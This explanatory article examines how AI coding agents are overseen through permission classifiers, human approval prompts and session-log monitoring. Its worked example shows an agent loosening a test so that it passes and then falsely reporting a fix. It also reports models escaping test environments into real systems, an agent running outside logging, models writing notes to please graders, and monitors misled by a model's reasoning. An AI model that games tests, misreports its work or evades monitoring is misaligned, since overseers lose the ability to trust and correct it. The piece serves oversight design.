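A classifier can miss an unauthorised action because it misapplies a rule or because nobody gave it the rule. Yang, Zhou and colleagues separated these causes in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026). They ran the AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

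Claude Code's classifier let through 13 of 24 unauthorised actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones. Codex let through 78 of 84 unauthorised actions, and Qwen Code let through 28 of 35. None of the three was significantly more likely to block an unauthorised action than an authorised one.

In 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions, the agent broke a rule that wasn't in the request or any earlier tool result. One user, for example, asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership. The high miss rate on AmPermBench is therefore largely due to missing information, and a person with only the same request would also have had to guess.

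Yang and colleagues then added a statement of scope to each request, which named the permitted environment, owner and, for most tasks, software component. They submitted the same recorded actions again:

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | Wrong blocks, original request | Wrong blocks, scope stated |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
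| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% is 16 of 24 actions. The classifier missed 13 of the same actions in the first run and 10 in a third, so its verdict on an unclear case can change from one run to the next.

Stating the scope also helped the agents. When the full tasks were rerun with the scope stated, none of the 384 runs included an unauthorised action, and the share of Claude Code's runs that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. But the statements came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas real users will leave things out.

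Using a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the classifier reduced Claude Code's misses from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the model refused all 197 second-stage requests and the harness treats a refusal as a block. In a separate set of 224 harmless actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The experiment also bears on Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results. Yang and colleagues used a common procedure with ten model settings and found that adding tool results to the original requests left the overall miss rate about the same (58% without them, 62% with them). When the scope was stated, adding them cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. Information about who owns a job is useful only if the classifier's input also states that ownership matters. But the experiment didn't put planted instructions in that input, the main danger Anthropic wants to avoid. A team can compromise by using a hook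 to pass on selected facts, such as a job's owner, without the whole result.

The classifier still made some errors when it had recognised the lack of permission. In one run with the scope stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations usually mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

The easiest improvement for the engineer is to make a more precise request. "Delete my merged branches from the server, only those starting with `ana/`" gives the agent and the classifier a clear limit to compare with the command. If the limit always applies, she can put it in the project's instruction file, which both read.

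### Hardening against deliberate attacks

Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks, including data theft and other failures, into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

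Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those include attacks Anthropic had used to make the changes, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement carries over to new cases.

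The 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17%, because Apollo designed its attacks to be malicious, while the 52 overeager actions were well meant. More context about a repository helps expose a leak, but it doesn't show what a user meant by "clean up". In a separate study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but those commands were also clearly dangerous.

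### How many blocks would be right

The share of blocks that are correct depends on how rare dangerous actions are, as it did with the engineer's 1,000 tool calls. The following example assumes that a company's agents send 200,000 calls to the classifier each week and that 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. Both numbers are invented. The example uses the error rates Anthropic reported in March, 0.4% false positives and 17% misses.

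| | Total | Blocked | Let through |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Dangerous calls | 20 | about 17 | about 3 |
| Harmless calls | 199,980 | about 800 | about 199,180 |

Of roughly 817 blocks, only 17 are correct, or about 1 in 48. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each block, checking them all would take about 27 hours a week.

Catching more of the dangerous calls would hardly change this. A classifier that caught all of them would still produce 20 correct blocks and 800 wrong ones. Halving the false positive rate would double the share of blocks that are correct, but only to about 4%. If dangerous calls were ten times as common, about 17% of blocks would be correct.

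Because wrong blocks are common, a high number of blocks is weak evidence that a classifier is preventing harm. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session with only 26 harmless calls would have a 10% chance of a wrong block.

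It makes more sense to send most blocked actions back to the agent and involve a person only when the agent can't find another way. OpenAI does this in Codex, where a second agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720. After four of the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. The other three reached the user, who would have faced 720 prompts without the reviewing agent.

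Claude Code's threshold of three blocks in a row has a similar effect. If wrong blocks occurred independently at a rate of 0.4%, three consecutive calls would all be wrongly blocked about once in 16 million tries. Three blocks in a row therefore probably mean that the agent keeps attempting something forbidden, or that the classifier lacks a fact about the company's systems, such as the name of a trusted server. A person can usually address either problem.

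Some actions are worth a person's review every time, even if they are rarely wrong. An ask rule can send these to the user before the classifier checks them. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call himself. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, including recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it.

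The three dangerous calls that the classifier let through are among the more than 199,000 it allowed, so no way of handling blocked calls helps with them. Even a reviewer who read every blocked call would never see them.

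## Asking a person to approve each action

A person who approved every action would at least see the three dangerous calls that the classifier let through. In live approval, the harness pauses before a tool call, shows it to the user and waits for an answer. In Claude Code, this is Manual mode, which according to Anthropic's *Permission modes* requires approval for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network. Auto mode is the default, so users must switch to Manual mode to approve each action. If a script starts the session and nobody is there to answer, Manual mode blocks any call that needs approval, unless a rule or hook has already allowed it.

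The engineer has an advantage over a classifier because she knows what she meant by "Clean up the old branches", and she may know that `login-old` belongs to a colleague. But live approval protects her only if she reads each request and can tell from it what the action would do.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic tested this in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who answered permission prompts while doing coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text had changed.

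The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
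| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16. The commands that got past the classifier therefore seem to have been harder for people to catch too, which makes a person a weaker backup than the 13.6% suggests.

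The testers also stopped fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who had reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Tiredness explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

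Anthropic was studying its own product and used the results to justify a new default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers on a real project. It's unclear how experienced they were, since Anthropic calls them professional testers in the text of the announcement and developers in the chart. The published results cover only dangerous commands, so they don't show how often the testers or the classifier would have stopped a harmless one.

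For these reasons, 13.6% is a poor estimate of how well an engineer would protect her own server. But she would have to do more than six times as well as the testers to match the classifier on these commands.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, but they reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan is a proposal that the agent writes after reading the project and before editing it. The user can approve the plan, change it or tell the agent to keep planning.

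Many users may be clicking without reading, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but the rate alone doesn't show this. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a user who read every request and refused only the dangerous ones would still approve 99.9%. Users also often reject a plan to ask for a better one, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. The contrast does suggest that people engage more with a plan, which describes the whole task in ordinary language and needs only one decision.

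Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, and came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

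This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, 24 harmful sessions would be 6.3% of 381 flagged sessions but 2.4% of 1,000. Auto mode could look safer just because the systems flagged more of its harmless sessions. Anthropic doesn't report the number of sessions in each group or how often the grading model agreed with a person.

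Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Similarly, Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal Codex users had allowed every command that begins with `python`.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the problem was automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. A team that relies on live approval should therefore check whether its engineers have automatic approval turned on.

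### Why people approve without reading

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many prompts. Two independent surveys from late 2026 suggest that this is common among developers.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and the same share said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." But 76.6% said they check more carefully when a request would write, delete or gain extra privileges. People seem to save their attention for requests that look risky, so they could miss a harmful command that looks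 routine.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a gap that could be due to chance. A manager therefore can't assume that a developer who reviews code carefully also reads permission prompts closely.

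Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they needed to do because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more prompts without close review. A survey can't show whether training would help, but this one gives little reason to expect that a warning about past incidents would be enough.

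Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people can misjudge how carefully they check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers agent-written code that sometimes contained a hidden fault. The programmers fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 tasks. Of the confidence ratings they gave for the tasks they failed, 79% were 4 or 5 out of 5.

A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, and the programmers were reviewing finished code rather than permission prompts, but the difference suggests that a few correct results can be enough to make people relax.

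The wider problem is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting evidence against them. It can affect even people who aren't tired. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this kind of supervision by having 113 people from outside the software industry oversee an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task.

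The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 unrequested actions they saw (40.3%). Some of those approvals may have been genuine choices, since most people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, people still approved 32% of the unrequested actions, including reading private messages and permanently deleting a file.

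Fewer prompts didn't make people stricter. In a second group, a model handled 8 routine actions and asked participants about the other 10, and they approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions. A third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about under those rules.

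### What a person needs to see

People also approve harmful actions because the request doesn't contain the information they need to judge them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products show a single raw command. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever is in the script. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't help, because it doesn't show the script's contents.

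In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to have better information. In one of their examples, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

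The researchers asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, not code. Each volunteer used one of four types of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
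| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the action's consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but that difference could be due to chance. Stating it didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps; people approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with either of the two fuller prompts. Software also has to work out the consequence before a prompt can state it. In a separate test, the researchers' program detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and a person who relied on its statements would get no warning about the rest.

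Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies used different tasks and dangers. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers also only had to judge requests, half of which were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were busy coding and saw only one planted danger among many routine prompts, which is much closer to an engineer's normal day.

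People can do well when supervision is their main task. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants who supervised an agent as it used websites were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But some missed actions while switching attention between the agent's written plan and the screen.

### When to ask for approval

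Live approval is worthwhile when requests are few, the stakes are high and the person can judge the action. If they can't tell what the action would do, their approval gives no protection, even when requests are rare and important.

A person can read each request carefully only if there are few enough of them. At 35 seconds each, roughly the time people needed with the fuller prompts, the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample would take a person about seven hours. The 3 that remained after automated review would take less than two minutes.

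It also matters which prompts remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates users who become more likely to approve with every prompt, and concludes that showing fewer prompts helps only if the ones that remain are important. The simulation assumes a rate of fatigue, so it can't show how many prompts a real person can handle. Yan's results also suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't enough, since people who saw fewer were no stricter.

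Asking a person to approve an action is worth the interruption when the stakes are high. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even though its own study found that people missed 86% of dangerous commands. It is reasonable to expect better from an engineer who leaves auto mode for one delicate change, because that engineer knows the system, expects danger and has only a few commands to read. However, Anthropic's study didn't test people in that situation. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers also wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

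The reviewer has to stay familiar with the system, which becomes harder as the agent does more of the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that supervising automation weakens the skills needed to supervise it, particularly for rare events. A team that keeps an engineer as the last check on production changes should therefore let her make some of those changes herself.

A person can judge a request to send a message to someone else, because the request can contain the full text and the recipient, and the sender is the best judge of both. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Nuro switches out of auto mode when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, so that he can check each comment before it goes out.

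Deleting a remote branch can meet the same conditions if the engineer narrows the request. She can write a hook that returns `ask` only when a push would delete a branch, including the short form `git push origin :login-old`, instead of setting an ask rule on every `git push`. Auto mode still shows her prompts that a hook requires. The hook can also look up who last changed the branch and whether anyone has merged it, and put both facts in the prompt, because "Delete login-old, last changed by Ben, not merged?" is much easier to answer than a raw command.

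The engineer's deny rule already covers the secrets file, so live approval isn't needed there. Live approval also helps little with the weakened tests, because she would have to judge each test edit before the repair was finished. She can judge those edits better afterward, using the finished code and the log.

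## Choosing and reading session logs after the work is done

When the agent reports that all tests pass, the engineer can review everything it did in the session log. If she finds that it changed three test files and no source code, it has probably weakened the tests instead of fixing the program, although each edit looked ordinary when the agent proposed it.

A person who reviews a finished session can see what followed a doubtful step and how the work turned out. They can also take longer, because nobody is waiting for an answer. People in Hossain and colleagues' experiment typically decided on an approval request in under 40 seconds, but someone reading a log can spend twenty minutes on one edit and ask a colleague about it.

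But log review can't prevent anything that happened in the session. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, relies on log review mainly for actions that someone can reverse, or that do little harm compared with the benefit of discovering the behaviour. Weakening a test fits that description, but sending a password to a stranger doesn't, so a guardrail needs to block it.

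### The steps of a log review

1. Record every session, including what subagents did, and keep the state of the files before and after.
2. Select the sessions to check. A small team can take all of them, while a large one takes a share of each type of work.
3. Run a monitor over the selected sessions to flag those that a person should see.
4. Read the flagged sessions, and some that the monitor didn't flag.
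5. Judge each session against what the user asked for, and write down the reasons.
6. Respond by repairing the damage, looking for the same behaviour in other sessions and changing whatever allowed it.

If the first step fails, the others can't be done. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an agent at Anthropic that ran outside the company's logging. One of its subagents deleted a large number of jobs from a computing cluster, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the subagent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but has no record to confirm this.

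The engineer has only one session a week, so she can skip the second and third steps and read every log herself, which a company with thousands of sessions a day can't do.

### How Anthropic checks its own agents

Anthropic's staff use agents heavily for coding and research, and the company runs monitors over the logs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, devotes an appendix to this system. One monitor reads only the model's output, including its written reasoning. A second monitor also reads the prompt, which contains the session up to that point. ai.rud.is lists how much traffic each one checks:

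| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent harnesses | Output only | All |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls with real effects, from common coding harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

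Anthropic gave the same percentages in April. At that time, the prompt-and-output monitor also checked everything that the output-only monitor flagged.

The percentages apply to single exchanges, each made up of one prompt and the model's output. The monitor is therefore much more likely to check some part of a long session than of a short one. If it samples a share s of exchanges independently, its chance of checking at least one of k exchanges is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ:

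| Share of exchanges sampled | Session with 1 exchange | 10 exchanges | 100 exchanges |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

Earlier actions are more likely to be sampled, because the prompts of later exchanges still contain them. At a 25% sampling rate, an action followed by nine more exchanges of the sampled kind has a 94% chance of appearing in a sample, while the last action of the session has only a 25% chance. Oversight of that last action depends heavily on the output-only monitor, which checks everything in common harnesses as long as the output includes written reasoning.

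Automated monitoring produces far more flags than people can read. In Anthropic's April figures, the prompt-and-output monitor flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it checked. A second stage discarded 95% of those flags, leaving about one exchange in 2,000. Another model summarised what remained, and researchers read around 50 sessions a week. The weekly number was about the same in August.

The second stage can discard something important. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a human reader, probably because Anthropic had set the second stage to look for more serious risks, such as sabotage of safety research. A company that mainly worries about lost work would have to set its filter differently.

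Anthropic also acknowledges that its monitoring misses some agent use and can be turned off in simple ways, whose details it withholds. The coverage figures have little outside confirmation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes' *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but the review was based only on the report itself, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

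The August percentages are already partly out of date. Anthropic had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents by the end of that month, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

### How many sessions to read

If a share p of all sessions contains some behaviour, such as weakening a test, a randomly chosen session lacks it with probability 1 − p, and n such sessions all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n sessions is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

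If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of sessions, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions all lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, a team needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which means n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). For a behaviour in 1% of sessions, that is 298.07, so the team has to read 299.

| Share of sessions with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in 50 random sessions | Sessions needed for a 95% chance | Time needed at 50 a week |
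| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 10% | 99% | 29 | 1 week |
| 5% | 92% | 59 | 2 weeks |
| 1% | 39% | 299 | 6 weeks |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,995 | 60 weeks |

A random sample of 50 sessions a week is plenty for finding a common fault, but in most weeks it would miss a behaviour that occurs in 1% of sessions. At a company with 10,000 sessions a week, that behaviour would occur in about 100 of them.

If a reader finds no instance of a behaviour in n sessions, the team can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than about 3/n of all sessions. Finding none in 50 sessions therefore rules out only rates above about 6%, and it takes 300 sessions to rule out rates above about 1%.

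These numbers hold only if the reader recognises the behaviour every time it appears. That is optimistic, given how often the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study left a hidden fault in place. A reader who notices half of the cases must read 598 sessions instead of 299 to have the same chance of catching a behaviour that occurs in 1% of sessions.

The numbers also apply only when nobody knows where to look. Suppose one team runs 2% of a company's sessions, and the behaviour occurs in half of that team's sessions and nowhere else. The overall rate is then 1%. A random sample of 299 sessions from the whole company would have a 95% chance of including the behaviour, while ten sessions from that team would have a 99.9% chance. It is therefore worth drawing a few sessions from every team and type of task before drawing the rest at random.

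Anthropic argues that a model that attempted something seriously harmful would probably do so more than once, which would give the monitors a second chance to catch it. The argument assumes that the model is equally likely to make the attempt at each of many opportunities. Under that assumption, the chance of exactly one attempt is at most about 37%, so the model is more likely to make either no attempt or several.

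If a model makes one attempt on average, the chance of no attempt is about 37%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. A model that makes any attempt therefore has a 58% chance of making only one. Repeats become likely at higher rates. With an average of three attempts, a model that makes at least one has an 84% chance of making another. Log review is therefore much better suited to habits than to single acts, and a team that fears a single act needs to block it.

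### Why flagged sessions can't show how common a problem is

Reading flagged sessions is a much faster way of finding trouble. Suppose a company runs 10,000 sessions a week, and 100 of them contain a weakened test. Its monitor flags 80% of those and 1% of the other 9,900. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | Sessions | With a weakened test | Expected finds in 50 readings |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
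| Flagged | 179 | 80 | 22 |
| Not flagged | 9,821 | 20 | 0.1 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 |

A person who reads 50 flagged sessions finds about 22 weakened tests, compared with one every two weeks from random reading. The rate among flagged sessions, about 44%, is far above the true rate of 1% because it depends on how the monitor works as well as on how the agents behave.

The company can't rely on changes in that figure either. If an update reduced the share of weakened tests that the monitor flagged to only 40%, the reader would find about 14 in 50. A manager might conclude that the agents had improved, even though they were weakening as many tests as before.

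A random sample doesn't have this problem, because the monitor doesn't affect which sessions are in it. It can also reveal kinds of behaviour that the monitor wasn't set up to detect. Its weakness is that it turns up few cases. In the example, someone would have to read about 1,470 unflagged sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 weakened tests that the monitor missed.

A company that can read 50 sessions a week could take 35 from the flagged ones and 15 at random. It would still find about 16 weakened tests a week, and after 20 weeks it would have 300 random sessions, enough to detect a behaviour that occurs in 1% of sessions. It has to record the two groups separately, because adding flagged sessions to the random ones would bias the estimate of how often a behaviour occurs.

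When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, it used models to score most of the logs, but its researchers also spent tens of hours reading logs themselves. They chose a substantial minority of the logs they read at random, by searching for particular words, or in other ways that didn't depend on a model's score. They found few important cases that the scoring models had missed. Judging by the arithmetic above, that result is good evidence about common behaviour but much weaker evidence about rare behaviour.

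### Searching old logs for a known problem

Once a team knows what it is looking for, it can search every log it has kept. Anthropic did this in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two searches for cases where a Claude model reached the real internet during a test and broke into someone else's system.

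The first search covered about 141,000 logs from security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic used an agent to search them because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly. The search found three incidents but missed a set of logs that also involved internet access. Staff came across those logs in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them that dated from January.

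The mistake seems to have been in the second step, selection. A reviewer can't find an incident in a log that wasn't selected, however carefully they read the others. A team can guard against this by comparing its list of sessions with a separate count, such as the number of sessions on its model supplier's bill.

For the second search, Anthropic collected about 481 million logs, including those of subagents and training runs. A first stage filtered these for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million logs, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those, because a person spending ten minutes on each would have needed more than 750 years of full-time work. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

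The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search, so they were an easier test than an incident it didn't know about. The search looked only for harm involving the internet, so it can't show that the sessions were free of other kinds of harm.

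Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questions whether Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour at all, since it found the first incidents only because events at OpenAI had prompted it to look. The criticism is fair for tests of this kind. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests, partly while they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the logs afterward. Its monitoring of internal coding agents was much more complete.

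Old logs also let a team run a missed check later. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons were off for the contractors who rate its models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access during that time. The same fault stopped the filters from recording what they would have flagged, but the conversations still existed, so Anthropic ran a newer model over them. According to ai.rud.is, a review of the 62 flagged conversations that weren't deliberate tests found no evidence of concerning misuse.

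The engineer can run a small search of the same kind. If she finds one loosened test, she can list every past session that edited a file in the test folder and read only those edits. If the session she already knows about isn't on the list, her search is too narrow.

### What to look for in a session

Suppose the engineer's log contains these steps, among others:

| Step | What the log contains | What she notes |
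| :- | :- | :- |
| 1 | Her request to get the tests to pass without changing the secrets file | The task and its limit |
| 4 | A test run in which an invoice total is 0.40 too high | The program has a real fault |
| 7 | An edit to `test_invoice.py` that raises the permitted error from 0.01 to 1.00 | The test now accepts the wrong total |
| 8 | A test run in which everything passes | No source file has changed since step 4 |
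| 9 | A closing message: "Fixed a rounding problem. All tests pass." | The second sentence is true and the first is false |

She starts with the request, because she can't judge whether an action went too far without knowing what she asked for. Next she compares the files before and after the session, which leads her to the edit in step 7. Then she reads the tool calls and results around that edit. She reads what the agent wrote about it last.

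Suppose the agent wrote before step 7 that the old limit was "too strict for decimal arithmetic". She has already seen in step 4 that the total was wrong by 0.40, which is far too much for a rounding error. If she had read the agent's explanation first, she might have accepted it, since computers do make tiny rounding errors with decimals.

In July, Anthropic's staff described the incidents in their own logs as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, largely because Claude had kept writing that it believed the internet was simulated. By September, they had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and that there had been plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

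A monitor can also be misled by the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning, and found that they would have missed the most serious of the three incidents it had studied closely, because they accepted the reasoning that no real system was involved. In another test, copies of the same model were shown the result of each tool call without the rest of the session, and were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. This supports reading the results before the model's explanation, and a team could set up a monitor to do the same.

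Besides actions that nobody asked for, some signs are worth checking in any session:

- The agent changed something that measures its own work, such as a test, a test setting or a log.
- A guardrail blocked an action, and the agent achieved the same result in another way.
- The agent used a password or access key that the task didn't call for.
- The closing message leaves out a change or describes it wrongly.
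- The agent has a strange habit that no rule covers.

The last of these can indicate a training problem, even if it looks like a quirk. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. This was one of several signs that the model had learned to please whatever was grading it, and Anthropic discarded three days of training.

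The engineer's notes should let a colleague find the same step and disagree with her. For the session above, she could write:

| Field | Entry |
| :- | :- |
| Session and step | weekly-tests-14, step 7 |
| How she chose the session | Reads every session |
| What the user asked for | Passing tests |
| What the agent did | Raised the permitted error from 0.01 to 1.00 |
| Verdict | Not authorised |
| Reason | The total was wrong by 0.40, and no source file changed |
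| Can someone undo it? | Yes, from version control |
| Response | Old limit restored, fault in the program still open |

The review form needs a "can't tell" option. If the error in step 4 had been 0.012, the old limit might have been too strict, and the reviewer would have needed to ask whoever wrote the test. If her only options were "authorised" and "not authorised", she would have had to guess, and nobody could have told later which of her verdicts were guesses.

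### When people dismiss a correct flag

A monitor's correct flag doesn't help if the reviewer rejects it. In spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged environments that were broken or that a model could cheat in, and a person then decided whether each flag was correct. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

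Anthropic doesn't report how often this happened, and the flags concerned environments, not session logs. But a log reviewer has the same task and faces the same temptation. In the earlier example, where only about 1 block in 48 was correct, a reviewer who dismissed every block without looking would be right 98% of the time but miss every danger.

Anthropic responds by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and working with the people who build the environments to make flags more precise. A team that reviews logs can similarly ask for evidence with each dismissal. Instead of writing "looks fine," a reviewer would cite something a colleague can check, such as "the user asked for this limit in her second message."

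To estimate how many dismissals are wrong, the team can also have a second person reread a random sample of the dismissed sessions without seeing the first verdict. If 5 out of 50 turn out to be real problems, roughly 10% of the dismissals are wrong, though a sample that small gives only a loose estimate.

### Responding to a finding

Anthropic staff report strange behaviour on an internal messaging channel, then decide how much effort it deserves. According to Anthropic's April update, they may reverse the damage, look for similar actions elsewhere, add a guardrail, change how the company trains its models or research the cause. They can set up a task force for a major problem, but may not investigate a rare failure with no clear route to serious harm. Anthropic had not tested how well these investigations work, and expected them to be less reliable where the evidence is ambiguous.

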